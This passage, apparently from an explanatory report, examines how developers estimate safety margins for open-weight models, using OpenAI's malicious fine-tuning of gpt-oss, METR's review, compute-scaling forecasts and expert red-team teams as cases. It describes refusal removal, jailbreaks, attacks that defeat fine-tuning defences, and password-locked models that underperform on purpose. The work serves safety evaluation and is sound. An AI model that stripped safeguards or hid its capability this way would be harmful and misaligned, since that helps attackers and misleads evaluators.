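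OpenAI's two answers are also in some tension. If a holistic judgement can override the thresholds, registering them in advance constrains the decision less than it seems to. There is a case for judgement, because a benchmark is an imperfect measure of how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen, and a mechanical cut-off would give a flawed test the same weight as a good one. METR notes that OpenAI's framework provides for this kind of judgement, and that METR itself asked for clear criteria but had no remit to decide whether they were valid.

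The model card identifies one "indicative threshold", the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench. But on Tacit Knowledge, every model passes the 80th-percentile expert score, and none passes a higher baseline that OpenAI also reports. A stricter standard could make sense for a multiple-choice test, where guessing raises scores, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. Outsiders therefore have to guess the threshold T and the size of the margin.

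### Computation at run time

An attacker can continue to use more computation after training ends by having the model try each problem many times. METR asked for plots of how scores grow with this extra computation in both biology and cybersecurity, and it credits OpenAI with providing them for one evaluation. This slightly understates what OpenAI provided, because Wallace and colleagues also plotted repeated attempts at the capture-the-flag challenges. METR is right about biology, where the only such plot covers Tacit Knowledge.

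That plot shows results for consensus, a method in which several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer is used. Adding copies did not improve the score, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that consensus is not an effective way to draw out more capability.

Their conclusion seems right but narrow. Voting removes random slips, but it can't help when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose each copy has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right option and a 50 per cent chance of choosing one particular wrong option. A vote among a thousand copies will almost always get the question wrong. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, which leaves the average flat.

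Best-of-N might do better, because a good judge can pick out a correct answer even when few of the attempts produce it. A novice would be a poor judge of a virology protocol, but a second model might be a decent one. Best-of-N also works on free-text answers, where counting votes is awkward, and both protocol-debugging tests use free text. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much repeated attempts would have raised scores on either test. That measurement is probably the most important thing the declined recommendation would have supplied for estimating a safety margin.

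### Actors richer than the assumed attacker

In a footnote, METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker in the paper. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on gpt-oss and releases the new weights for others to build on, which falls outside the threat model.

Nobody at the start-up needs to intend harm, because dangerous capability could arise as a by-product of training for ordinary science, as Wallace and colleagues note. A well-funded company could spend more than seven figures. It might also have unpublished laboratory data and biologists to turn it into training tasks, both of which OpenAI's attack was short of. OpenAI's test budget may therefore be too small to match a company like this, as it would have to if it were meant to match the strongest group likely to publish its work.

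METR offers the example as a note on scope. It doesn't claim that gpt-oss would become dangerous if such a company retrained it, and it records no reply from OpenAI. One could object that withholding gpt-oss would change little, because a company with that much money would start from whichever open model was best. This objection is strong if an equally good model is already available, but it concerns marginal risk and doesn't address whether a retrained gpt-oss could reach High.

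### What being below o3 proves

Because the threshold T is hidden, the argument relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 or about level with it on OpenAI's tests, so it should be below High too. This argument is reasonable, and readers can follow it without knowing T.

However, it establishes only an order, and a safety margin is a distance. On any one test, the distance from the fine-tuned model's score to the threshold has two parts:

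T − S = (T − o3's score) + (o3's score − S)

OpenAI measured the gap between gpt-oss and o3, which was about 11 points on ProtocolQA, 6 or 7 on TroubleshootingBench, and roughly zero on the other two internal tests. The rest of the safety margin is the distance between o3 and a threshold that has not been disclosed. Where gpt-oss and o3 tie, that distance is the whole margin.

METR's observation that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests suggests that this distance was short. If we also use the expert scores as guesses at T, o3 was about 4 points short on TroubleshootingBench and about 3 short of the consensus score on Tacit Knowledge, according to the third-party summary of the charts. On ProtocolQA it was 3 points short of the median expert or 15 short of the higher baseline. Most of these gaps are small enough that better scaffolding could plausibly close them.

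A narrow gap was less of a problem for o3 itself, because OpenAI hosts that model and could have corrected a misjudgement. The same verdict is much less reassuring when OpenAI reuses it to justify publishing weights.

Wallace and colleagues also leave ChatGPT Agent out of their comparisons, though they mention that OpenAI had recently treated this hosted product as High in biology. Its scores on the same four tests would have let readers see roughly where T lay, between a model OpenAI considered below High and one it treated as High. OpenAI may have been acting out of caution, in which case these bounds would be loose but still informative.

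The argument is stronger for cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI judged both o3 and ChatGPT Agent to be well below the High threshold in that area, so a model that matches o3 has a wider margin below it.

In its biology comparison, the gpt-oss study also uses a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker could already extract from a hosted model, either by jailbreaking it (using prompts that get around its refusals) or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. Real attackers will usually extract less, so if gpt-oss only matches this version of o3, it may still give them help they did not already have.

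### The comparison with rival open models

Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival model maliciously, and they acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. They think most of the differences in set-up favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still scores higher really is more capable.

That reasoning holds for the fine-tuned gpt-oss. A good attack on a rival would raise its score or leave it unchanged, so the true gap between the worst-case models can't be wider than the one OpenAI reported. The reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI's other comparison, between the original gpt-oss and the original rivals. Two models with similar scores before fine-tuning may respond differently to the same training, and the study doesn't show which would gain more.

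Models also differ in how much they cost to fine-tune, and an attacker with a fixed budget need not train them equally. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion and uses only about 5 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A million dollars should therefore buy far more training on gpt-oss than on Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the factors their scores don't account for.

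In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about speed and cost. He approves of OpenAI's two-part test, which combines an absolute threshold with a limit on how far a release may advance open models, provided that a different answer would have stopped the release. But he is not convinced by the answer to the second part, and thinks one of the biology charts shows "a potentially substantial jump". He also worries that each developer can use the last release to justify the next.

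His main objection is that other developers can train their own models on gpt-oss's outputs, including its unfiltered reasoning, a practice called distillation. They can also study the model for clues to OpenAI's methods. He thinks the release was a huge mistake for this reason. A malicious fine-tuning test can't detect this effect because it measures only changes to gpt-oss, not improvements in other models that copy it.

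Other commentators he cites were kinder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which recommendations it had adopted, though he did not always understand its reasoning. The researcher David Manheim thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, but called that "a very low bar".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was mostly satisfied with the biology evaluations and thought the release made the world safer on balance. But he saw about a 25 per cent chance that people would later consider gpt-oss-120b High under OpenAI's own framework, which would mean the margin had been too small. This is one person's estimate, but it is useful because OpenAI published none.

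### Later open-weight releases

Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, is the clearest comparison from 2026. Meta released it on 10 August 2026 under a licence that allows anyone to modify it, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta distilled it from its larger model, Muse Spark. Meta's model card, as reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describes no malicious fine-tuning.

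Meta instead compared Muse Glimmer with other models. Because Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark, Meta's safety framework did not require an assessment, but its preparedness team did one as a precaution. For cybersecurity and loss of control, the team inferred that the risk was "moderate or lower" because the stronger Muse Spark 1.0 had received that rating. For chemistry and biology, it ran tests, including a set on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and found Muse Glimmer roughly in line with open models of its size and weaker than larger ones.

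The cyber inference is sound for the two models as Meta tested them, but Muse Glimmer might no longer be weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 if an attacker spent a million dollars training it on security tasks. OpenAI relied on a similar comparison with o3, but it first fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might.

The models of similar size were Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. Meta also included Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, for context. It beat Muse Glimmer on all six chemistry and biology tests in the card, by margins ranging from 17 points on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test to less than 2 on ProtocolQA. OpenAI's extra biology training added far less than 17 points to gpt-oss on any test, so similar fine-tuning would probably not close the largest gap, though a 2-point gap could easily disappear. The ProtocolQA scores in Meta's card are around 80 per cent, compared with 28 for the fine-tuned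 gpt-oss, most likely because Meta used the original multiple-choice questions and OpenAI had rewritten them to need written answers. The two companies' ProtocolQA scores are therefore not comparable.

Three of SecureBio's tests appear in both companies' results. OpenAI ran the virology test only on questions that need no images, and the third-party summary's figures for it are doubtful, so the table covers the other two:

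| | gpt-oss-120b after the full biology attack | OpenAI o3 | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.6 | 49.0 | 52.3 | 59.6 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.8 | 47.5 | 41.5 | 58.9 |

Kimi K3 scored higher in Meta's tests than gpt-oss did in OpenAI's, even after all of OpenAI's modifications. Muse Glimmer, which can run on a good home computer, came within about a point of the fine-tuned gpt-oss on the pathogen test. Both comparisons are tentative because the companies may have set up the tests differently, and the OpenAI figures come from the third-party summary of its charts.

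These scores support Meta's claim that Muse Glimmer adds little to what attackers can already download. They also show how much the claim depends on other open models. In its comparison, Meta takes the availability of those models as given and does not estimate how capable any of them would be after malicious fine-tuning.

Government testing can fill some of this gap. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came from outside the developer, whereas the gpt-oss study's main results came from the developer itself. But unlike a worst-case study, such a comparison only ranks a model relative to others, so an assessor would still have to estimate how much a determined attacker could add to the model's capabilities.

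## Can a curve of capability against compute predict what a larger budget would buy?

An evaluator can estimate what a larger budget would add by extending a compute-capability curve, which is fitted to the scores an attack reaches with different amounts of compute.

### Making the curve

The evaluator first chooses what to put on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's biology chart uses training steps, which are easy to record but don't show how much compute an attacker would need. Training compute can be plotted directly, in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Other axes measure how an attacker uses the finished model, by the number of attempts at each task or the number of tokens the model may process in each attempt.

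When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, one against training compute and the other against compute used at run time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces both. The compute axis in each is logarithmic, so every equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor.

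An attacker can use compute for both training and run time, but the combined gain may be less than the sum of the two separate gains. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examines small models trained with reinforcement learning under a cap on answer length. The training made them more accurate within the cap, but afterwards they gained less from longer answers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a run-time curve measured on the original model will hold for the fine-tuned version.

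Next, the evaluator needs scores at several budgets, which one long run can often supply. During training, they can pause at intervals to test the model. For run-time compute, they can let the model make a long attempt at each task, then work out which tasks it would have solved under a smaller limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of AI security agents, finds claims about budgets most credible when evaluators compare budgets this way, because the model, the benchmark and the attempt stay the same.

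The evaluator then fits a formula to the scores. The simplest is log-linear:

S(C) = a + b × log₂ C

Here S(C) is the score at C units of compute, a is the score at one unit, and b is the number of points that each doubling adds. The line never flattens, so if the evaluator extends it far enough it will predict a score above 100 per cent. A saturating curve has a ceiling:

S(C) = A − D / C^B

A is the ceiling, D is the gap between that ceiling and the model's score at one unit of compute, and B sets how fast the gap shrinks as compute grows. Each doubling of compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap.

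### Two forecasts from the same three scores

Consider again the model that scored 41 after the evaluator's fine-tuning, with a threshold of 54. Suppose it scored 30 with 1 unit of compute, 36 with 2 units and 41 with 4 units. The evaluator is worried about an attacker with 40 units, ten times the largest test.

For the log-linear curve, the best-fitting line has a = 30.2 and b = 5.5. Going from 1 unit to 40 takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 doublings, so the forecast is

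30.2 + 5.5 × 5.32 ≈ 59

For the saturating curve, suppose the evaluator assumes a ceiling of 50. The three scores are then 20, 14 and 9 points below it. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those distances gives D = 20.3 and B = 0.58, so the forecast is

50 − 20.3 / 40^0.58 ≈ 48

Both curves pass within half a point of every measured score, but one predicts that the attacker will score 5 points above the threshold and the other predicts 6 points below it.

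The evaluator could try to estimate the ceiling from the scores. The second doubling gained 5 points where the first had gained 6. If every later gain shrinks in the same proportion, the ceiling is 66, and the model scores about 52 at 40 units and crosses the threshold at about 65 units. This curve fits all three scores exactly, but small errors in the scores would greatly change the ceiling. If the middle score had been 35.5, the two gains would have been equal and there would be no ceiling. If it had been 37, the ceiling would have been 46. Errors of this size are common on the tests in the gpt-oss study, so three scores are almost no help in estimating where the curve will level off.

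A larger test would help, because the two original forecasts move apart as compute increases:

| Units of compute | Log-linear forecast | Forecast with a ceiling of 50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 46.7 | 43.9 | about 3 |
| 16 | 52.2 | 45.9 | about 6 |
| 40 | 59.4 | 47.6 | about 12 |

At 8 units, the evaluator would need roughly 1,300 test questions for the 3-point difference to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out chance. At 16 units, about 250 questions would be enough. TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, which gives a standard error of about 7 points for a score near 50 per cent, so even testing at 16 units would not separate the curves on that benchmark. The evaluator can avoid using all 40 units, since the log-linear curve reaches 54 at about 20.

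### Forecasting reinforcement learning from shorter runs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this kind of forecast on real training runs, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and held back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each of these problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct answers. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

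R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. When C is much larger than C_mid, this formula becomes the saturating one from the worked example.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The later scores followed the forecast closely. The team also forecast a larger model's results at 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000. Both forecasts were good, but they extended the budget by only a factor of two to three, and the evaluator in the worked example needs a factor of ten.

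The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. When the researchers fitted a power law (the saturating formula above) to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100 per cent, although the model levelled off near 65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that ceiling to 74. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5 from both starting points. Part of this stability may come from the fitting procedure, which only considered ceilings between 45 and 80 per cent and so could not have returned 100. An evaluator with a new model and an unfamiliar test would not know what range to allow.

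The researchers also measured progress on problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. In runs that used small batches of problems, these scores kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on machine-learning research, found that with two methods that optimise a solution at run time, scores held steady or rose in the settings the agents could see but fell in hidden settings. A rising curve can therefore overstate what an attacker would gain on a real task.

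### The curves in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues plot the score on Gryphon Free Response against the number of reinforcement-learning steps. Extending that curve would be a mistake because it mixes gains in compliance with gains in biological ability, and the two have different limits. Most of the rise came from removing refusals. Once the model answers every question, greater compliance can't raise the score further, so the score will rise more slowly even if the model can still learn more biology.

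An evaluator forecasting capability should start the curve from the helpful-only model. Wallace and colleagues did not extend any of their training curves, so they did not estimate what ten times as much training would have achieved.

The researchers looked more closely at run-time compute. Besides the flat consensus curve in biology, they plotted cybersecurity scores against k, the number of candidate commands the model could choose from at each step. Scores rose only slightly as k increased. Because the same model proposed and chose the commands, this result is little evidence about an attacker who has a better way to choose, such as a program that checks whether a command worked.

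#### 367 attempts

The study's only extrapolation concerns repeated attempts at the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to the pass@k scores:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, α would be 1, and the formula would give the chance of at least one success in k attempts. In practice, a model that has failed at a challenge often fails again in the same way. An α below 1 accounts for this by treating k attempts as fewer than k independent ones.

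The effect can be large. If p is 5 per cent, the score would reach 75 per cent after about 27 independent attempts, but it would take about 367 attempts if α is 0.56.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75 per cent, a calculation they describe as naive. They do not report p or α, so the values used here to reach the same number only illustrate how the formula works. In their chart caption, they also refer to hundreds of attempts, but for a target of 50 per cent, and they don't explain the difference.

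The formula also assumes that the model would solve every challenge given enough attempts. They chose it partly because it approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase. If a third of the professional challenges were beyond the model however often it tried, the true curve would flatten near 67 per cent and never reach 75. The fit is rough evidence that a few dozen attempts would not be enough, but it can't establish that a few hundred would be.

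Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on where they make them. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of tries may be feasible for well-resourced actors in a private environment, for example when searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Failed attempts there go unnoticed, and the attacker can often tell when one has succeeded because the program crashes or the attacker gains control of it.

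On a live system, each attempt may alert the defenders. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of detection over 367 attempts would be about 97 per cent. Wallace and colleagues therefore expect the need for so many attempts to deter attackers who must stay hidden. But an attacker who can obtain a copy of the target's software can practise on the copy and use only the successful method on the real system. The number of attempts is then a poor guide to the risk of detection, though it matters more when the attacker can't copy the target, as with a company's internal network or the people who work there.

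### Run-time budgets in cyber evaluations

An attacker can also let each attempt run for longer. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from agents with much larger budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

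AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could take it over a risk threshold. That gain would average about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget, close to the slope in the worked example. The extra computation is also cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, 367 attempts would cost under $4,000, though AISI's prices are for other models.

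AISI later extended the work to other kinds of task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks a model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had used the smaller limit for its published estimate that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 per cent steeper at the larger limit, so an evaluator who tests only at the smaller one will underestimate how fast a safety margin is shrinking.

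The AISI researchers also found that longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase brings another group of tasks within reach. This helps explain why the overall curve can rise so smoothly. It also means the curve's shape depends on the mix of task lengths in the test. If the test includes few long tasks, the curve may flatten because the model has few tasks left to solve.

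For a single long task, the curve may not rise smoothly. The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that AISI built, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who recorded only full completions at smaller budgets would have scored every model at zero, and any curve fitted to those scores would have predicted zero at 30 million. The scores of zero on OpenAI's cyber ranges are similarly poor evidence of what a larger budget would achieve. AISI avoids this problem by dividing The Last Ones into 32 steps and recording how many the model completes.

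#### Deciding whether a curve has flattened

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper covering up to twelve models and seven benchmarks, propose a simple check. They compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

growth at the limit = (S(limit) − S(limit / 2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 point is treated as weak growth. In the worked example, the last doubling raised the score from 36 to 41, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is far from flat.

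All ten models compared on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges were still gaining more than 1 point at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds even under the conditions of the test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models' scores had flattened within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and extending the budget to 10 million added only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the usual maximum also added 0.3 points.

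Extra spending doesn't affect all security tasks in the same way. *Beyond Success Rate* found that it raised scores on the offensive challenges in Cybench, but that more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher on a defensive benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps most when a model can use it to search, revise and check its work. If so, a curve from cybersecurity shouldn't be used in place of one from biology, where testing a protocol may take weeks in a laboratory.

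Several researchers want developers to use these curves in safety decisions. Cerruti argued in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026) that a model that looks safe under a small budget may be unsafe against attackers who use more compute, for instance by generating many versions of a prompt or using other models to improve an attack. Noam Brown, who researches reasoning models, proposed in the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers update their preparedness frameworks to cover realistic high-compute use.

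Most of the evidence for large run-time gains comes from tests at large budgets, not from forecasts that later proved correct. AISI says it is developing methods to estimate high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but it still lists whether this can be done as an open question. Until those methods have a track record, an evaluator who can afford the attacker's run-time budget should test at that budget. This is often possible at $10 an attempt, but few evaluators could match a seven-figure training budget.

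### A plateau may belong to the method

The main objection to all these curves is that the evaluator varies only the compute and keeps the training algorithm, data and tools fixed. A curve may therefore flatten because that combination has reached its limit, even though the model could still improve with a different one.

Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted ceiling for one recipe rose from 52 to 61 per cent when they computed the model's final layer with more precise numbers. Allowing longer answers during training also raised the ceiling, although it slowed progress at first. Some methods that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones. An evaluator who had fitted a curve to the less precise recipe would have forecast a ceiling of 52 per cent, and could have been quite confident in it because the setting that caused the error did not appear on the chart.

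A curve of capability against run-time compute can also be misleadingly flat. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model repeated nearly the same answer three or more times in a row. On HealthBench, this rule ended more than 99 per cent of attempts, so the flat part of the curve mostly covers tokens that the models never used. When they instead divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success if any of them succeeded, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.78, so the flat curve clearly did not mark the limit of what the models could produce. To benefit from this, however, an attacker would need some way to recognise the good answer.

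The training data can also limit what more compute achieves. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more compute meant more passes over the same training problems. If OpenAI had trained gpt-oss for ten times as long on its 264 security challenges, the training would still have included no real zero-days. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so ten to twenty of them would use up $1 million before the attacker had paid for any training. A curve of capability against compute can't show whether the attacker would gain more by spending that money on zero-days than on compute.

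Evaluators can fit curves for several methods and use the highest, and good methods may have similar ceilings. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe, then reversed the choices one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they approached it. Even the more precise calculation made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped a larger one. A developer that starts with a strong recipe, as OpenAI probably did, may therefore face less risk from an attacker who adjusts a few settings.

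This reply covers the methods the evaluator thought to try, but it gives less reassurance about new data or skilled attackers who change the approach altogether. A forecast below the threshold therefore applies only to an attacker who uses roughly the evaluator's methods with more compute. The developer needs extra margin for attackers who find a better method.

A forecast that capability will cross the threshold within a plausible attacker's budget is harder to dismiss, because a better method would only lower the budget needed to cross it. The developer could still object that the curve will flatten first, as it does in the worked example with a ceiling of 50, but it can check this by running a larger test before it publishes the weights.

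## What do expertise and persistence add to the tested attack?

Attackers who know more than the evaluator, or who keep trying for longer, may find methods that the evaluator can't predict from a compute-capability curve. An evaluator can prepare for them by having experts attack the model however they like and treating their best result as an upper bound on what real attackers would achieve. This is Redwood Research's bounding adversary approach, and it works only if the experts are at least as capable as the attackers they represent.

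### Standing in for the attacker

In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If both assumptions hold, the contractors should get at least as much dangerous performance out of the model as the terrorists could. The evaluator doesn't have to guess which methods the terrorists would use, because a larger and more skilled group should find them too.

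Comparing the team with the whole pool of attackers is cautious, because lone attackers work separately and the contractors only have to outdo the best of them. But the example counts only people, and time matters too. If each contractor works 40 hours a week for eight weeks, the team puts in 32,000 hours. An attacker who works 2,000 hours a year for five years puts in 10,000 hours, less than a third of the team's total. Twenty such attackers who share their findings put in 200,000 hours, about six times the team's total.

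Some work also can't be divided among 100 people. They can try 100 ideas in a week, but they can't finish a long series of experiments that quickly if each depends on the result of the last. Skill has to match the field, so 100 good programmers would be a poor substitute for a trained virologist. An attacker who lacks engineering skill at the time of the test may also get it later from another AI model, as *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out.

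The argument fails when the attacker is a state. A government can employ more than 100 specialists for years, and because its programme is secret, an evaluator who hired 1,000 contractors still couldn't show that they were better than the government's specialists. If the contractors failed to make the model dangerous, that would still be evidence that it is hard to do, but it wouldn't set an upper limit on what the state could achieve.

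It also fails for the whole research community, though Redwood Research has a partial answer for hosted models. The contractors can read the same published papers as the terrorists, so they stay competitive without being better than every researcher in the world, as long as the developer has them repeat the test whenever a new method appears. Repeating the test helps little once the weights are public, so the original team would have had to outdo attackers who use research that nobody has done yet. The developer therefore has to forecast how much that research will add.

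Even when a team is a good stand-in for a determined attacker, its result applies only to the tasks it attempted. A team that can't make the model debug a laboratory protocol has tested one obstacle to making a weapon, and the evaluator still needs a separate argument about the others.

### What can make up for lost time

An evaluator with a few weeks can partly make up for the lack of time by starting with advantages that attackers lack. This is fairly easy with a hosted model, because a team that has the weights and a version trained not to refuse is far ahead of a customer who can only send prompts.

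Those two advantages give the test team much less of a lead over someone attacking an open-weight model, who also has the weights and can usually remove the refusals easily. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained published defences against malicious fine-tuning into ordinary open-weight models, then attacked the protected versions. Two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. A helpful-only model therefore saves the test team some work at the start but gives it no lasting lead over such an attacker.

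An evaluator's advantage from better training tools should last longer. OpenAI emphasises that its attack on gpt-oss used its "field-leading training stack", which few attackers could have matched in August 2025. This advantage shrinks as good reinforcement-learning software becomes public, and it helps only with attacks that depend on training.

Expert data may be the hardest advantage for an attacker to copy. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained without hazardous biology texts, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating one widely used collection of weapons-related documents and test questions. That collection is a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous material, which they suspect would take considerably more expertise to assemble.

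Expert demonstrations can also limit a model's performance. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one machine-learning research benchmark checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts. Training such an agent to imitate the experts might remove a strategy that suits it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if the model happens to find the better strategy during training, but a human team may not know what strategy to look for.

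Time still matters, even with all these advantages. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside evaluators with a short window can use basic prompting and find obvious weaknesses, but that their elicitation may be shallow. With a longer window, they can build tests for the particular model, fix their own bugs, and repeat the tests to reduce the effect of chance. There is no obvious way to convert the other advantages into time, so an evaluator may reasonably think that an excellent training stack is worth months of an attacker's time but struggle to say how many.

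### Could another team do better?

METR judges whether a team has done enough with a practical test, which asks whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. If so, the original score is too low to use.

To answer this, METR recommends reading the failed attempts and sorting them by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a badly formatted command, or a model that gives up with most of its budget left. The evaluator should fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the attempt and let it continue, or count it as a success.
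- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. The team should try to train them away on practice tasks, but can let any that remain count against the model in the final test.
- Tradeoffs are failures where the fix may cause trouble elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, but a model that never checks will make more mistakes. The team can treat these as spurious, or look for a reasonable compromise on the practice tasks.

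METR would let the team stop once it has dealt with all the major causes of failure, or once it has fixed the top five and new kinds keep appearing.

By this standard, the cyber part of the gpt-oss study looks unfinished. The model's errors in calling tools and handling time limits seem spurious, and another team could probably have fixed them within days. Its tendency to abandon promising approaches is more of a tradeoff, because a model that never abandons an approach will waste time on dead ends. It's harder to name an equally quick fix for the biology results.

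METR also suggests testing the evaluators. One way is to give them a model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The organisers know how well the model does with the password, so they can measure how much of that ability the team recovers without it. Another is to bring in a rival team after the first has finished and see whether it gets a higher score. METR describes its guidance as informed guesswork that it has not confirmed by experiment, and this second check would be a good way to start confirming it.

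The words "rapidly and predictably" make this a test of the team's competence. An attacker may take two years and succeed with a method that nobody predicted, so the safety margin may still have to cover a lot even if a team passes METR's test.

### What a report should say about the team

Readers need to know what a testing team did to judge whether it is a good stand-in for an attacker. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) make a comparison with household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A burglar with more time might still open it, so a buyer who expects burglars to have all night knows to look for a better safe.

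A developer could describe a fine-tuning test in the same way. It might report that six people, including two virologists and two reinforcement-learning engineers, worked a total of 1,500 hours over six weeks and used $400,000 of compute without raising the score above 41. Anyone worried about a better-equipped attacker could then see whether the team had too little expertise, time or compute to represent that attacker.

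The report should also list the methods that failed and when the last improvement came, because the final score alone doesn't show whether more work would have raised it. Suppose two teams both finish with a score of 41. One had scored 33 after two weeks and 38 after four, so it was still improving when it stopped. The other had reached 40 after two weeks, then tried ten more methods and gained a single point. The second team's result is much better evidence that another month would add little.

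McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard that covers part of this. They ask developers to identify the exact model version, describe elicitation techniques in sufficient detail, give results under alternative testing conditions, and say how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. Where details could help attackers, they recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. That arrangement would suit a list of attack methods, because the successful methods are both the most informative and the most dangerous to publish.

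Developers' published policies are often vague on these points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 75 per cent for matching its elicitation to the resources of likely attackers. That developer's policy mentions fine-tuning, tools and multi-agent systems, but the reviewers still wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers have and how much compute it would use for fine-tuning. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues saw no public evidence that the leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing their models with safeguards removed.

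Some research papers give more detail about the attack, though not about the people who carried it out. O'Brien and colleagues report the number of training steps, the amount of text, the hardware and the running time, and that mixing harmless text into the training data did not strengthen their attack. *A Few Steps Further*, a 2026 study of attacks that continue for longer than usual, lists 96 attack runs totaling 324,000 training steps and states that it has no total for GPU-hours. Wallace and colleagues give useful descriptions of several methods that added little to gpt-oss's cyber scores, but they don't report what the attack cost. In all these cases, computer time is a poor proxy for hours of skilled work, because a run that takes one night may follow months of choosing the right settings.

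### Small changes that overturn a result

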